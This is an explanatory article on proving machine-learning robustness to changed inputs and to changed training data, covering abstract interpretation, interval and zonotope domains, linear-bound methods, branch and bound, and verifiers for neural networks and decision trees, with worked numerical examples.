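# Verifying robustness to changed training data and to changed inputs

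## What are the two kinds of robustness, and what does it mean to prove them?

In machine learning, robustness means that a small change to the data a system receives does not change its prediction. The change can be to the input on which a trained model makes its prediction, or to the data used to train the model. For both cases, researchers have found ways to prove that a given prediction stays the same under every change of a stated kind, including changes that nobody has tested. Several of these methods come from abstract interpretation, a program analysis technique that runs a program on a whole set of possible values at once.

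### Training sets, learners and models

A training set, T, is a collection of examples, each of which pairs features that describe a thing with a label, which is the correct answer or what someone believed was correct. For a malware detector, the thing might be a file, the features might be its size and the system functions it calls, and the label might be "harmless" or "malware". The learner, L, is the algorithm that turns a training set into a model. The model, M = L(T), is a function that takes the features x of a new file and returns a label. L(T)(x) therefore means "train on T, then apply the resulting model to x".

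The arithmetic below uses a learner much simpler than real ones, so that readers can check every figure by hand. This majority learner counts the labels in T and produces a model that predicts the more common label for every file, whatever its features. Given seven harmless files and three pieces of malware, it produces a model that always predicts "harmless".

### The two definitions

Test-time robustness concerns a fixed, trained model. Choose an input x and a neighbourhood N(x), the set of inputs that count as slight variations of x. The prediction for x is robust at test time if

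M(x′) = M(x) for every x′ in N(x).

*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) uses the example of a greyscale image of a handwritten digit. The image has 784 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, and the neighbourhood contains every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than 0.1. The threat behind this definition is called evasion. In one example from the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by the US standards agency NIST (2025), researchers misled a road-sign classifier by putting black and white stickers on the signs.

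Training-time robustness keeps the input fixed and lets the training set vary. Let the perturbed set Δ(T) contain every training set that counts as an allowed variant of T. The prediction for x is robust at training time if

L(T′)(x) = L(T)(x) for every T′ in Δ(T).

This definition comes from *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* (Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2019), which introduced Antidote, a verifier for decision trees. The corresponding attack is data poisoning, in which an attacker inserts, removes or alters training examples to change what the model predicts. Malware detection is again an example, since attackers can, as NIST describes, submit their own files to the threat-intelligence platforms from which detectors learn. The labels may come from anti-virus signatures or another outside process, so that the attackers control only the files' contents, but this can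 be enough to poison the detector.

The first formula has a single model M on both sides. In the second, the learner produces a separate model for each T′, so a proof has to cover the learner as well as the models.

Neither property implies the other. The majority learner's model ignores its input, so altering a file never changes the prediction, but enough malware in the training set will flip it. Another learner might ignore its training set and always return the rule "malware if the file is larger than 10 megabytes". Poisoning cannot change that rule, but a file of exactly 10 megabytes changes class when it grows by one byte. Some attacks change both the training data and the input. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later adds the same pattern to an input. Ruling this out requires proving L(T′)(x′) = L(T)(x) for all allowed pairs of T′ and x′.

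Both formulas compare one prediction with another, and the true label of x appears in neither. A wrong prediction can be perfectly robust.

The second formula also assumes that L is deterministic, so the same training set always yields the same model. Decision-tree learners nearly satisfy this, but equally good choices can tie, so Drews and colleagues had to cover every way of breaking a tie. Neural network training is less deterministic because it usually starts from random numbers and goes through the examples in shuffled order. In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) therefore fix the starting values, the order of the data and settings such as the number of training steps across all variants of the training set. Their guarantees hold only under these assumptions. They note that the assumptions could be relaxed, but this would take more computation and give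 weaker guarantees.

### What may change in the training data

A claim of training-time robustness means little unless it specifies Δ(T). Four kinds of change are common in the literature, usually with a limit n, called the budget, on the number of examples affected. The last column of the table applies each to the majority learner, with its seven harmless files and three pieces of malware, for n = 2.

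| Change | Contents of Δ(T) | Worst case, harmless against malware |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | T without up to n of its examples | 5 to 3, still "harmless" |
| Insertion | T with up to n new examples | 7 to 5, still "harmless" |
| Label flips | T with different labels on up to n examples | 5 to 5, a tie |
| Bounded changes to features | T with the features of up to n examples shifted by at most ε | 7 to 3, still "harmless" |

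The effect of a given budget depends on the kind of change allowed. Flipping a label moves a vote from one side to the other, so it changes the margin by twice as much as removing an example. Changing features has no effect on the majority learner, which doesn't use them, but it matters a great deal for most learners. Sosnin and colleagues measure feature changes with a norm, a standard measure of the size of the difference between two lists of numbers. They require ‖x − x̃‖ ≤ ε for each altered example and separately limit how far a numerical label may move. They also treat replacement, which is removal followed by insertion of the same number of examples. Two replacements can again bring the majority learner's vote to 5 to 5.

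"Robust to two insertions" can mean two different things, depending on whether the proof starts from the training set before or after the attack. Drews and colleagues start from a set T that may already be poisoned, and ask whether any set the attacker could have started from would have given a different answer. If the attacker inserted up to n examples, the clean set is T without them. Nobody knows which examples those are, so to prove robustness to insertions, Δ(T) has to contain every set made by removing up to n examples from T. Sosnin and colleagues instead start from a given training set and consider everything it could become. The formula is the same in both cases.

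Neither formula includes an attacker, so the changes need not be malicious. A digit with a drip of ink on it is a changed input. If a thermometer is accurate to half a degree, every temperature in a training set could be off by up to half a degree, which is a bounded change to features with ε = 0.5 and a budget that covers the whole set. If a value is missing, Δ(T) contains one training set for each value it could have had. Sosnin and colleagues add two cases from data protection. When people ask a company to delete their records, the company may want to know whether a prediction would change without those records, which is a question about removal. Differential privacy, a mathematical standard for limiting what a system's outputs reveal about any one person, leads to a question about replacing a single record.

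### Abstract interpretation on ten files

The French computer scientists Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced abstract interpretation in 1977 as a general theory of program analysis. The ten files can illustrate how it works. Suppose an attacker may have inserted up to two of them. Then Δ(T) contains T itself, the ten sets with one file missing and the forty-five sets with two missing. We could check the prediction directly by training on each of these 56 sets and comparing the results.

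Abstract interpretation replaces the 56 training sets with one compact description. Whichever files are removed, the number h of harmless files lies in the interval [5, 7] and the number m of malware files in [1, 3]. Intervals, together with the rules for calculating with them, form an abstract domain. The concretisation, γ, maps a description back to everything it stands for, here nine combinations of whole numbers. Only six of these can occur; h = 5 and m = 1, for instance, would take four removals. The extra combinations are allowed, as long as the description includes every combination that can occur.

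The model predicts "harmless" when h − m is positive. To subtract intervals one needs an abstract transformer, a version of the program step that works on descriptions and covers every concrete outcome. For subtraction it is

[a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c],

because the difference is smallest when the first number is as low and the second as high as possible. The result is [5 − 3, 7 − 1] = [2, 6]. Every number in that interval is positive, so all 56 models predict "harmless". One subtraction has done the work of 56 training runs.

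Programs also branch, and an analysis often cannot tell which branch a run will take. A variant learner might double the harmless count whenever the training set has fewer than nine files. Only some of the 56 sets are that small, so the analysis follows both branches and gets [5, 7] without doubling and [10, 14] with it. The join merges these results into a single description that covers both. For intervals, it takes the lower of the lower limits and the higher of the upper limits, which gives [5, 14]. This interval includes 8 and 9, which neither branch can produce. Joins keep an analysis small, but they are one of the main places where it loses precision.

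The result is a proof because each transformer is sound. If f is a step of the program and f# is its abstract version, soundness means that for every description a and every concrete value c in γ(a), f(c) lies in γ(f#(a)). Albarghouthi points out, for neural networks, that chaining sound transformers together gives a sound transformer. So once soundness is proved for each basic operation, such as addition or multiplication, the analysis is sound for any program made of those operations.

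### Sound, but seldom complete

A sound method never declares a non-robust case robust, and a complete method recognises every robust case. Interval analysis is sound but not complete, as the ten files also show. Suppose the program implements the same model by comparing the share of harmless files, h/(h + m), with one half instead of checking the sign of h − m. The interval for h + m is [6, 10], so the interval for the share runs from 5/10 to 7/6. The upper limit is impossible, since no share exceeds 1, but it does not affect the proof. The proof fails because the lower limit is exactly one half, so the analysis cannot exclude a tie. The true minimum is 5/8, so the prediction is in fact robust.

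The loss arises because interval arithmetic treats the h in the numerator and the h in the denominator as if they could take different values. Albarghouthi shows this with a tiny network that adds x and −x. The output is always 0, but for x in [0, 1] interval arithmetic gives [−1, 1]. The same loss occurs in real verifiers. The *Communications of the ACM* version of *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* gives an example with seven white points and two black points, of which up to two may be removed. The computed lower limit for the share of white points is 5/9, but the correct figure is 5/7.

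Richer domains can keep track of such relations. Polyhedra, for example, describe sets by linear inequalities between several variables. *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (2025) describes the usual trade-off, which is that polyhedra are often more precise than intervals but require a lot of computation. There is in general no single best transformer for a given step, so designers have to choose.

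When researchers give up completeness in verifying robustness, they do so mostly to gain speed. For programs in general, completeness is out of reach. Cousot's online introduction to the field, *Abstract Interpretation*, explains that non-trivial properties of programs are undecidable, so an automatic tool must sometimes fail to finish, give a wrong answer or raise a false alarm. That argument has less force here, because a trained network performs a fixed number of operations and a set of removals is finite. For a learner that always halts, retraining on every member of Δ(T) is therefore a sound and complete method, but it is far too slow beyond toy sizes.

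When a sound but incomplete method finds no proof, the prediction may be fragile or the analysis may have been too coarse. Only a concrete counterexample, which is an altered input or training set that changes the prediction, can settle which. Papers also differ in what they call these methods. Sosnin and colleagues reserve "verification" for methods that are both sound and complete and use "certification" for the rest, while Drews and colleagues call their incomplete method verification.

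Soundness holds only relative to the mathematical description of the program, and most analyses treat numbers as exact reals, although computers round them. Albarghouthi cites work in which networks proved robust over the real numbers were not robust in the rounded arithmetic that computers use.

### One input at a time

Both properties are local. A proof of test-time robustness covers one image and its neighbourhood, and a proof of training-time robustness covers one input x and one training set T. Proving robustness for another input requires repeating at least part of the work.

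Requiring test-time robustness at every input would be too strict. Any classifier that tells digits apart has a boundary between its classes, and an image close enough to the boundary changes class under a tiny alteration, as it should. A training-time guarantee for all inputs would require that no allowed change to the training data alter any of the model's predictions. The majority learner can meet this requirement because its model gives the same answer for every input. If a learner draws a boundary through its data, changing the data will usually move the boundary at least a little, and the inputs it passes over will change class.

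Researchers take a set of test examples, try to prove that the model's prediction is robust on each one, and report how many proofs succeed. The most common summary is certified accuracy, the share of test examples for which the prediction is correct and proven to stay the same under every allowed change. If a model classifies 90 of 100 test images correctly and a verifier proves 60 of those 90 predictions robust, the certified accuracy is 60 percent. The other 30 correct predictions may be fragile, or they may be robust but the method was too imprecise to prove it.

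## How is robustness to changed inputs verified?

A neural network takes its input as a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, so the set of allowed inputs is simple to describe. A greyscale image with 784 pixels is a point in a space of 784 dimensions. If every pixel may change by up to ε, the allowed images fill a box around that point. Two images describe the whole box, one with every pixel at its lowest allowed value and one with every pixel at its highest. The box contains too many images to test one by one. Even two possible values per pixel would give 2^784 images, as Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) note in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*.

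Measuring distance differently changes the shape of the set of allowed inputs. In *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) allow any input x within distance ε of the original input x₀, written ‖x − x₀‖ₚ ≤ ε, where p selects the norm. With p = ∞, the distance is the largest change to any single number, which gives the box. With p = 2, it is ordinary straight-line distance, which gives a ball.

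Some changes, such as rotations, fit these shapes badly. Rotating an image alters many pixels together, and a single box around all the rotated copies also contains many images that are not rotations. Singh and colleagues found that this made the analysis too imprecise, so they split the range of angles into small intervals and proved robustness for each interval separately.

### Propagating a box through the layers

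A neural network calculates in layers. Each neuron forms a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, usually adds a constant, and applies a simple function to the result. The most common choice is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero. To verify robustness, one starts with the box of allowed inputs and works out, layer by layer, which values each neuron can take.

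*MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024), a paper about changes to training data, uses the following small network to illustrate a single pass through a model. The inputs x1 and x2 each lie in [0, 2], so the input region is a box with centre (1, 1) and ε = 1.

| Step | Interval |
|---|---|
| x3 = x1 + x2 | [0, 4] |
| x4 = x1 − x2 | [−2, 2] |
| x5 = ReLU(x3) | [0, 4] |
| x6 = ReLU(x4) | [0, 2] |
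| output = −x5 + x6 | [−4, 2] |

Suppose the output is a suspicion score for a file, and the network predicts "malware" when the score exceeds 1.5. At the centre of the box the score is −2, so the network predicts "harmless". The interval for the output reaches 2, so interval analysis cannot prove that the network predicts "harmless" for the whole box.

It does hold. If x1 is at least as large as x2, then x6 = x1 − x2 and the output is −2·x2. If x1 is smaller, then x6 = 0 and the output is −x1 − x2. Across both cases, the exact range of the output is [−4, 0].

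The first four intervals in the table are exact, and only the last step introduces an error. The output can't be 2, because that would need x5 = 0 and x6 = 2 at the same time, but x5 is 0 only when both inputs are 0, and x6 is 2 only when x1 = 2 and x2 = 0. As with the share of harmless files earlier, the intervals leave out a relationship, here that x3 and x4 depend on the same inputs. In a deeper network, the next layer would start from this overly wide interval and widen it further.

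### Zonotopes and AI2

A zonotope is a description that keeps some of these links. It writes every neuron as a centre plus multiples of shared noise terms, each of which can be anything from −1 to 1. With noise terms e1 and e2 for the two inputs, the example becomes

x1 = 1 + e1, x2 = 1 + e2,

x3 = 2 + e1 + e2, x4 = e1 − e2.

Because e1 and e2 appear in both x3 and x4, the description records how the two neurons move together. Weighted sums are exact in this form. ReLU is also exact for x3, which is never negative, so x5 = x3. For x4, which can have either sign, the graph of ReLU has a kink and no single expression of this kind can follow it. One can, however, enclose the graph between two parallel lines. For x4 in [−2, 2], ReLU(x4) always lies between 0.5·x4 and 0.5·x4 + 1, and a new noise term e3 covers the gap:

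x6 = 0.5·x4 + 0.5 + 0.5·e3.

Substituting everything into the output gives −1.5 − 0.5·e1 − 1.5·e2 + 0.5·e3. The noise terms can move this by at most 2.5 in either direction, so the output lies in [−4, 1]. This interval is still wider than the exact range, but all of it is below 1.5, which proves the prediction robust.

Gehr, Mirman and colleagues (2018) were the first to use abstract interpretation on networks of realistic size, with an analyser called *AI2*. They showed how to write the common types of layer as combinations of weighted sums and case distinctions, so any abstract domain can analyse the network if it supports weighted sums, joins and an operation that restricts a description to the values satisfying a condition. For ReLU, AI2 restricts the description once to negative values, which it sets to zero, and once to the remaining values, which it leaves unchanged, and then joins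 the results. They proved that this procedure is sound for every network built from such layers.

AI2 could use boxes, zonotopes, polyhedra, or sets containing a limited number of zonotopes, which lose less precision at joins. To compare these domains, Gehr and colleagues took ten images of handwritten digits and allowed bright pixels to become brighter, with six different limits, which gave 60 properties to prove. On a fully connected network with 1,800 neurons, boxes proved 11 properties, zonotopes proved 43, and sets of up to 64 zonotopes proved 45. Polyhedra, the most precise domain, took several days even on the smallest networks. Tracking the links between neurons therefore helped a great deal in practice, but only when it took little computation.

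The AI2 paper also reports a test of Reluplex, a sound and complete solver that was then the state of the art. Given an hour per property, Reluplex proved none of the 60 on the same network, but it refuted some by finding counterexamples. AI2 cannot produce counterexamples, so the properties it failed to prove remained undecided. Its main advance was scale. It could prove properties of convolutional networks, the standard type for images, with 53,000 neurons.

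Gehr and colleagues also used AI2 to compare defences against an attack that shifts an image along a fixed direction. The shifted images form a line segment, which a zonotope describes exactly. Over 20 images, the average shift that AI2 could prove harmless was 0.026 for an undefended network and 0.209 for one trained on images from a stronger version of the attack. For two other defences, the averages were 0.031 and 0.042.

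AI2 handled ReLU slowly because joining zonotopes takes a lot of computation. The parallel-line formula used above comes from its successor, DeepZ, which Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018) describe in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*. The formula needs no joins and uses the slope that encloses the smallest area. DeepZ also rounds lower limits down and upper limits up, so its proofs hold for the rounded arithmetic of real computers.

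### Linear bounds

A zonotope has to enclose ReLU between parallel lines. DeepPoly, the method in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, drops this restriction. It gives each neuron one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound in terms of earlier neurons, along with an ordinary interval. For x6 in the example, the bounds are

0 ≤ x6 ≤ 0.5·x4 + 1.

To find the highest possible output, DeepPoly starts at the end of the network and replaces each neuron by its bound until only the inputs remain:

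−x5 + x6 ≤ −x3 + 0.5·x4 + 1 = −0.5·x1 − 1.5·x2 + 1.

The right-hand side is largest when both inputs are 0, where it equals 1. The lower limit is −4, so the result is again [−4, 1]. Replacing each neuron by its interval immediately would have given an upper limit of 2, as in interval analysis. The upper limit of 1 is tighter because the method substitutes numbers only after the shared inputs have had a chance to cancel.

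The same trick helps to compare a network's class scores. In an example by Singh and colleagues, one class has the score x9 + x10 + 1, which lies in [1, 5.5], and the other has the score x10, which lies in [0, 2]. Subtracting the intervals gives a lower limit of −1 for the difference, which isn't enough to prove that the first class always scores higher. Subtracting the expressions first cancels x10 and leaves x9 + 1, which is always positive because x9 is never negative, so the first class always wins.

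ReLU has two good lower bounds, 0 and x4, and DeepPoly keeps only the one that encloses the smaller area. If it kept both, each later neuron would need bounds for every combination of them, and the number of bounds could grow exponentially. Keeping only one is harmless in the example because the excess comes from the upper line. When both inputs are 0, x4 and ReLU(x4) are both 0, but the upper line allows x6 = 1.

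CROWN, the method of Zhang and colleagues, also carries linear bounds back to the input. It works for smooth functions such as the sigmoid as well as for ReLU, and it has a formula for the last step. If the output is at most a·x + c, its maximum over the allowed inputs is

a·x₀ + c + ε‖a‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

In the example, a = (−0.5, −1.5), c = 1 and x₀ = (1, 1). For the box, p = ∞ and q = 1, so the formula gives −2 + 1 + 2 = 1, as before. For a disc of radius 1 around the same centre, p = q = 2, and the same formula gives about 0.58. The limit is tighter because the disc is a smaller set of inputs than the box.

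If a ReLU's input can have either sign, the lower bound is sound with any slope between 0 and 1. A later version of CROWN adjusts these slopes by gradient ascent until the final bound stops improving.

### Making the answer complete

With a "malware" threshold of 0.5 instead of 1.5, the prediction is still robust, since the true maximum is 0, but neither zonotopes nor linear bounds can prove it. Both give an upper bound of 1 because x4 can have either sign. Researchers call such a neuron unstable.

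One remedy is to treat the two signs separately, as in the calculation of the exact range above. For each sign, the output is a linear expression whose limits over the box are easy to find. Both expressions give [−4, 0], so a single split is enough to find the exact range here.

*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a procedure called branch and bound. The verifier first computes a bound for the whole problem that is quick to compute, and stops if that bound decides the problem. Otherwise it picks an unstable neuron, splits the problem in two, computes a bound for each part, and keeps splitting any part that is still undecided. Once it has split every unstable neuron, the network is linear on each part and no approximation remains. With k unstable neurons there can be up to 2^k parts, so the method depends on bounds good enough to decide most parts early and on choosing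 well which neuron to split next. If time runs out, the bounds found so far are still sound.

CROWN's bounds do not take account of the condition that a split introduces. Suppose a later neuron in the example computed x2 − x1. In the part where x4 = x1 − x2 ≥ 0, this neuron cannot be positive, but the upper bound computed from the box alone is 2. Wang and colleagues solve this by adding a multiple β of the split condition to the expression, here β·(x1 − x2) with β ≥ 0. The added term is never negative in this part, so an upper bound on the sum is also an upper bound on the neuron. With β = 1 the sum is 0 everywhere, so the upper bound is 0, which is correct. Their verifier searches for good values of β automatically. A verifier that ignores split conditions when it computes bounds may fail to detect that a part contains no inputs, and it can then remain incomplete even after splitting every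 neuron.

Another route to completeness is mixed-integer programming, a type of optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) is an early example of this approach. For x6, a variable a that must be 0 or 1 records the sign of x4, and four inequalities express ReLU exactly:

x6 ≥ 0, x6 ≥ x4, x6 ≤ 2a, x6 ≤ x4 + 2(1 − a).

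These inequalities force x6 = x4 when a = 1 and x6 = 0 when a = 0. Maximising and minimising the output under these constraints gives [−4, 0], the range that Lorenz and colleagues report. If a could be any number between 0 and 1, the last two inequalities would allow x6 to rise to 0.5·x4 + 1, which is the upper line from DeepPoly. The maximum would then be 1 again, so in this example the approximate answer differs from the exact one only because it drops the requirement that a be a whole number.

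Most current verifiers combine bound propagation with splits on the signs of ReLU inputs, according to *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026). *Closing the Loop* (2026) adds that they may also split the set of inputs, and that graphics processors can bound the many resulting parts in parallel. The search tree can still grow exponentially, so verifiers rely heavily on heuristics to keep it small, as *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) explains. The entrants described in the contest report *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) include CORA, which propagates zonotopes in large batches, and Bright, which uses branch and bound and can pass difficult parts to a mixed-integer solver.

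### Boxes for decision trees

Plain boxes work much better for decision trees than for neural networks. A typical tree applies a series of tests of the form "xᵢ ≤ k", and each test splits a box into two smaller boxes. If x₁ and x₂ lie in [0, 2], the test "x₁ ≤ 1" leaves x₁ in [0, 1] on one side and in (1, 2] on the other, with x₂ unchanged. The two smaller boxes contain exactly the inputs in the original box, so for a single tree one can find exactly which leaves the allowed inputs reach.

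Most practical systems combine many trees into a forest and add or average their scores, which brings back the problem of shared inputs. For example, two trees might both test whether x1 ≤ 1. One adds 1 to the suspicion score if the condition is true and subtracts 2 if it is false, while the other subtracts 2 if it is true and adds 1 if it is false. The total is always −1, but adding the trees' separate ranges of [−2, 1] gives [−4, 2].

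In *Abstract Interpretation of Decision Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, Ranzato and Zanella (2020) present silva, a verifier that removes this error by refinement. If the score ranges don't determine the label, silva cuts the box along the leaves of one tree and tries again on each piece. In the example, one cut at x1 = 1 is enough because each tree then gives a single value on each side, and the total is −1. In general, silva goes through the forest tree by tree. After the last tree, each piece reaches just one leaf in every tree, so the answer is exact. They proved that the method is complete whenever the abstract domain represents the trees' questions exactly. Boxes do this for questions about one feature, but questions that compare two features need a richer domain, such as octagons. When a prediction is not robust, silva returns a whole box of counterexamples.

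Ranzato and Zanella tested silva on 10,000 images of handwritten digits, allowing each pixel to change by one brightness level on a scale from 0 to 255. A forest of 25 trees, each up to 25 questions deep, classified 96.2 percent of the images correctly, but was both correct and robust on only 39.3 percent. The test took about 29 seconds. Because silva reached a verdict on every image, the low figure is due to the forest, not to imprecision in the analysis. An ensemble of 50 gradient-boosted trees, which a learner builds one after another to correct earlier errors, was both correct and robust on 94 percent of the images.

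Complete verification can be slow here too, because the number of pieces can multiply with each added tree. On a data set of electrical measurements, silva reached a definite answer for 99.8 percent of the inputs to one boosted ensemble in under 30 seconds each, but the slowest took about 23 minutes.

### What these methods take for granted

All of these methods analyse a trained model whose parameters are fixed. In the example network, the weights are the known numbers 1 and −1. Multiplying a linear expression by a known number gives another linear expression, so zonotopes and linear bounds lose no precision on weighted sums. If the weights were also uncertain, the first layer would multiply one unknown by another, and the result would no longer be linear. Silva likewise treats every question and leaf score in the forest as fixed.

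The allowed inputs all have the same length, so a single box or ball can contain them. The analysis follows one forward pass, from the input through each layer to the output. A network of this kind is a program without loops, so the number of steps is known in advance and approximation errors can build up only over the network's depth. Training repeats a forward pass, a gradient calculation and a weight update many times, and Sosnin and colleagues conclude that test-time methods do not apply to it directly.

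## What changes when the training set is what varies?

To prove either kind of robustness, one describes everything that might vary and then runs a program on the description. Drews and colleagues say the two problems differ in what has to be abstracted. For test-time robustness, it is sets of inputs, which Gehr and colleagues could describe with existing domains such as intervals and zonotopes. Training-time robustness requires descriptions of sets of training sets, and Drews and colleagues designed a new domain for them.

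*Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees* (Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021) gives a different reason, which concerns the program rather than the data. It calls test-time robustness the simpler problem because it doesn't require considering how a learner behaves on sets of training sets. Verifying a learner is also harder because it produces a model instead of a label and uses the same altered example many times.

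The difficulty depends on how closely a compact description can fit the variants, and how much precision the program's steps then lose, rather than on the number of variants. A training set of 1,000 examples has about 10^23 variants with up to ten examples removed. Drews and colleagues list such numbers among the main challenges, but they only rule out retraining on every variant. Abstract interpretation can handle even infinite sets. A box of images with real-valued pixels contains infinitely many images, and interval analysis covers them all in one pass. For changed training data, Antidote took 90 seconds to prove that a decision tree's label for one digit would not change if any 192 of the 13,007 training examples were removed, a task that would otherwise take about 10^432 training runs. Meyer and colleagues even cover infinitely many variants, which arise when records with real-valued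 features may be missing from T.

### Describing a set of sets

Training sets can differ in size, whereas the inputs to a neural network all have the same length. The order of the training examples also makes no difference to many learners.

One way to turn a training set into a vector is to give each of the N examples in T a membership bit, which is 1 if the example is present and 0 if someone has removed it. Suppose that up to n examples may be missing, with n at least 1. In T itself every bit is 1. For each example, Δ(T) also contains the training set that lacks only that example, and there its bit is 0. Every bit therefore takes both values, and the smallest box around all the allowed vectors is

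[0, 1]^N.

This box contains every subset of T, including the empty training set, and does not depend on the budget n. For the ten files of the first section, it covers 1,024 training sets when only 56 are allowed. The number of harmless files, h, could range from 0 to 7, and the number of malware files, m, from 0 to 3. The difference h − m would lie in [−3, 7], which is too wide to prove anything because it includes both positive and negative values.

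A single constraint on the bits b₁, …, b_N restores the budget:

(1 − b₁) + (1 − b₂) + … + (1 − b_N) ≤ n.

With n = 2, exactly the 56 allowed training sets satisfy it. The difference h − m is lowest when both removed files are harmless, since each such removal lowers it by 1, from 4 to 2 in total. Removing two malware files raises it to 6. The difference therefore lies in [2, 6], and the proof succeeds.

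The first section obtained the same result from plain intervals, [5, 7] for h and [1, 3] for m. Those intervals worked because they described counts, which a budget of two can change only slightly, rather than which examples are in the training set. The majority learner uses only these two counts. A learner that tests file size also needs separate counts for large and small files, and every further test requires finer ones. Nobody knows in advance which tests the learner will use, so the description has to provide the counts for any group of examples. Drews and colleagues do this by keeping the training set itself together with the number n.

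Budgets cause the same problem at test time. In a few-pixel attack, the attacker may change at most t pixels of an image, each by as much as the brightness scale allows. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, point out that the smallest box around the allowed images is the entire input space, and no useful classifier gives the same answer everywhere in it. Their solution is again to constrain a sum. For each pixel, they divide the distance it has moved by the largest distance it could have moved in that direction, and they require these ratios to add up to at most t. They prove that the box and this constraint together give the convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains all the allowed images. By their volume formula, the hull fills about 1/33,000 of the box when there are 20 pixels and a budget of five.

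One finds the minimum of a linear function over the hull by subtracting the t largest decreases that single pixels can cause, just as one removes the most damaging files. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen built this calculation into an existing complete verifier, which then ran between 1.24 and 7.07 times as fast on its hardest benchmarks. The problem remains combinatorial, though. *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) notes that there are about 2.4 × 10^12 sets of pixels to consider for a 28 × 28 image and a budget of five. Its verifier uses branch and bound, but branches on which pixels have changed. With that budget, it verified 87.2 percent of the test cases on fully connected networks, compared with 42.5 percent for the best earlier method.

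A limit on the number of changes is therefore awkward to describe in either setting. Training sets can also change in size, whereas an altered pixel stays in its place and the image still has 784 pixels. A missing example changes the total by which a learner divides, which is why the share h/(h + m) was harder to bound than the difference h − m. Neural network training usually processes the examples in small groups called batches, so a missing example could also push every later example into a different place. Sosnin and colleagues exclude this by assuming a fixed order, so a removal only makes one batch smaller. An inserted example is a further problem because it has no counterpart in T and its features could be anything.

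### Analysing the learner

Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2024), in *FullCert*, a method that analyses neural network training with intervals, give their own reasons why training is harder to certify than a prediction:

- A prediction depends on a single data point, while training depends on a large set of them, so an attacker can alter many points at once.
- A prediction takes one forward pass. Training takes a forward and a backward pass for every example, usually in several rounds through the data.

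They add that exact verification is already computationally hard for a single forward pass. Training involves many more steps. Suppose a three-layer network trains on 1,000 examples in batches of 100, for ten passes through the data. It makes 100 updates, each with three layers forwards and three backwards, so the analysis has to go through 600 layer operations in sequence, compared with three for a single forward pass.

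The operations are also harder to abstract, because the weights are uncertain from the first update on. Take a weight w in [0.9, 1.1] and a value x in [0, 2]. As zonotopes they are w = 1 + 0.1·e1 and x = 1 + e2, and their product is

w·x = 1 + 0.1·e1 + e2 + 0.1·e1·e2.

The last term is the product of two noise terms, which a zonotope cannot express. The verifier must replace this product with a new noise term, 0.1·e3, which loses its link to the other two. Zonotopes therefore lose precision even on weighted sums, which they handle exactly at test time. Lorenz and colleagues chose intervals for FullCert because they are easy to multiply and fast to compute.

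The backward pass adds another complication because the gradient calculation uses the derivative of ReLU, which jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. ReLU itself is continuous, so a small change to its input has a small effect on its output. But whenever a neuron's input could have either sign, the interval for its derivative is [0, 1], however narrow the interval for the input.

A decision-tree learner doesn't use gradients. At each stage, it scores a list of candidate questions, picks the one with the best score, divides the examples by their answers, and repeats the procedure on each part. Suppose lower scores are better, and the analysis finds that one question scores somewhere in [2, 4] and another somewhere in [3, 5]. Either question could be picked, so the analysis has to allow for both. Each would divide the examples differently, so a small uncertainty about a score can become a large uncertainty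 about which examples reach the next stage.

Even the list of candidate thresholds can depend on the training set. The learner that Drews and colleagues analyse places thresholds for numerical features halfway between neighbouring values. If three neighbouring values are 3, 4 and 7, it considers 3.5 and 5.5. If the example with the value 4 is missing, it considers 5 instead. The learner also branches on the training data directly, since it stops early when all the remaining examples have the same label. A finished tree branches on its input, but its tests are fixed, and a box of inputs can be split exactly along them.

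### Representing the models

When the inputs vary, the analysis ends with a range for each class score. A learner outputs a model, so running it on every training set in Δ(T) produces a set of models, and a verifier must either represent this set or verify robustness without representing it.

Neural networks allow a direct representation. Their architecture stays the same throughout training, so a model is a list of weights, and parameter bounds enclose all the possible lists in a box. To verify a prediction, one then runs x through a network whose weights are intervals. Sosnin and colleagues justify this step with an inequality. Let Θ be any set that contains all the weights that training on an allowed variant can produce, and let J measure how badly a model behaves. Then

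max J(L(T′)) over all T′ in Δ(T) ≤ max J(θ) over all θ in Θ.

If the right-hand side is acceptable, no allowed change to the training data can do unacceptable harm. The converse does not hold, because Θ usually contains weights that no training set in Δ(T) would produce. But a single analysis of the training run can be reused for every input checked later.

Decision trees have no fixed list of parameters. One variant of the training set may produce a tree with two questions, and another may produce a tree with five, in a different order. Drews and colleagues regard abstracting whole sets of trees as a difficult problem in itself, and they avoid it. An input x takes only one path from the top of a tree to a leaf, so they analyse a version of the learner that builds only this path and returns the label at its end. The output is then a label, as at test time. However, another input may take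 a different path, so the abstract training has to be run again for it.

### One change, many uses

Test-time analysis already loses precision when one uncertain value appears twice, as in the network that adds x and −x. Training repeats this problem many times, because a neural network learner uses each example in every round and a decision-tree learner counts it in the score of every candidate question. An altered example stays the same each time it is used. If the abstract domain does not record this, the analysis also covers an attacker who can choose a new alteration at each use.

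A learner with one weight w and one training example makes the effect visible. The weight starts at 0, and each step moves it towards the label y by one and a half times the remaining distance, so that it overshoots and then comes back:

w ← w + 1.5·(y − w) = −0.5·w + 1.5·y.

Suppose the label may be anything from 1 to 3.

| | w after one step | w after two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Label is 1 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
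| Label is 3 | 4.5 | 2.25 |
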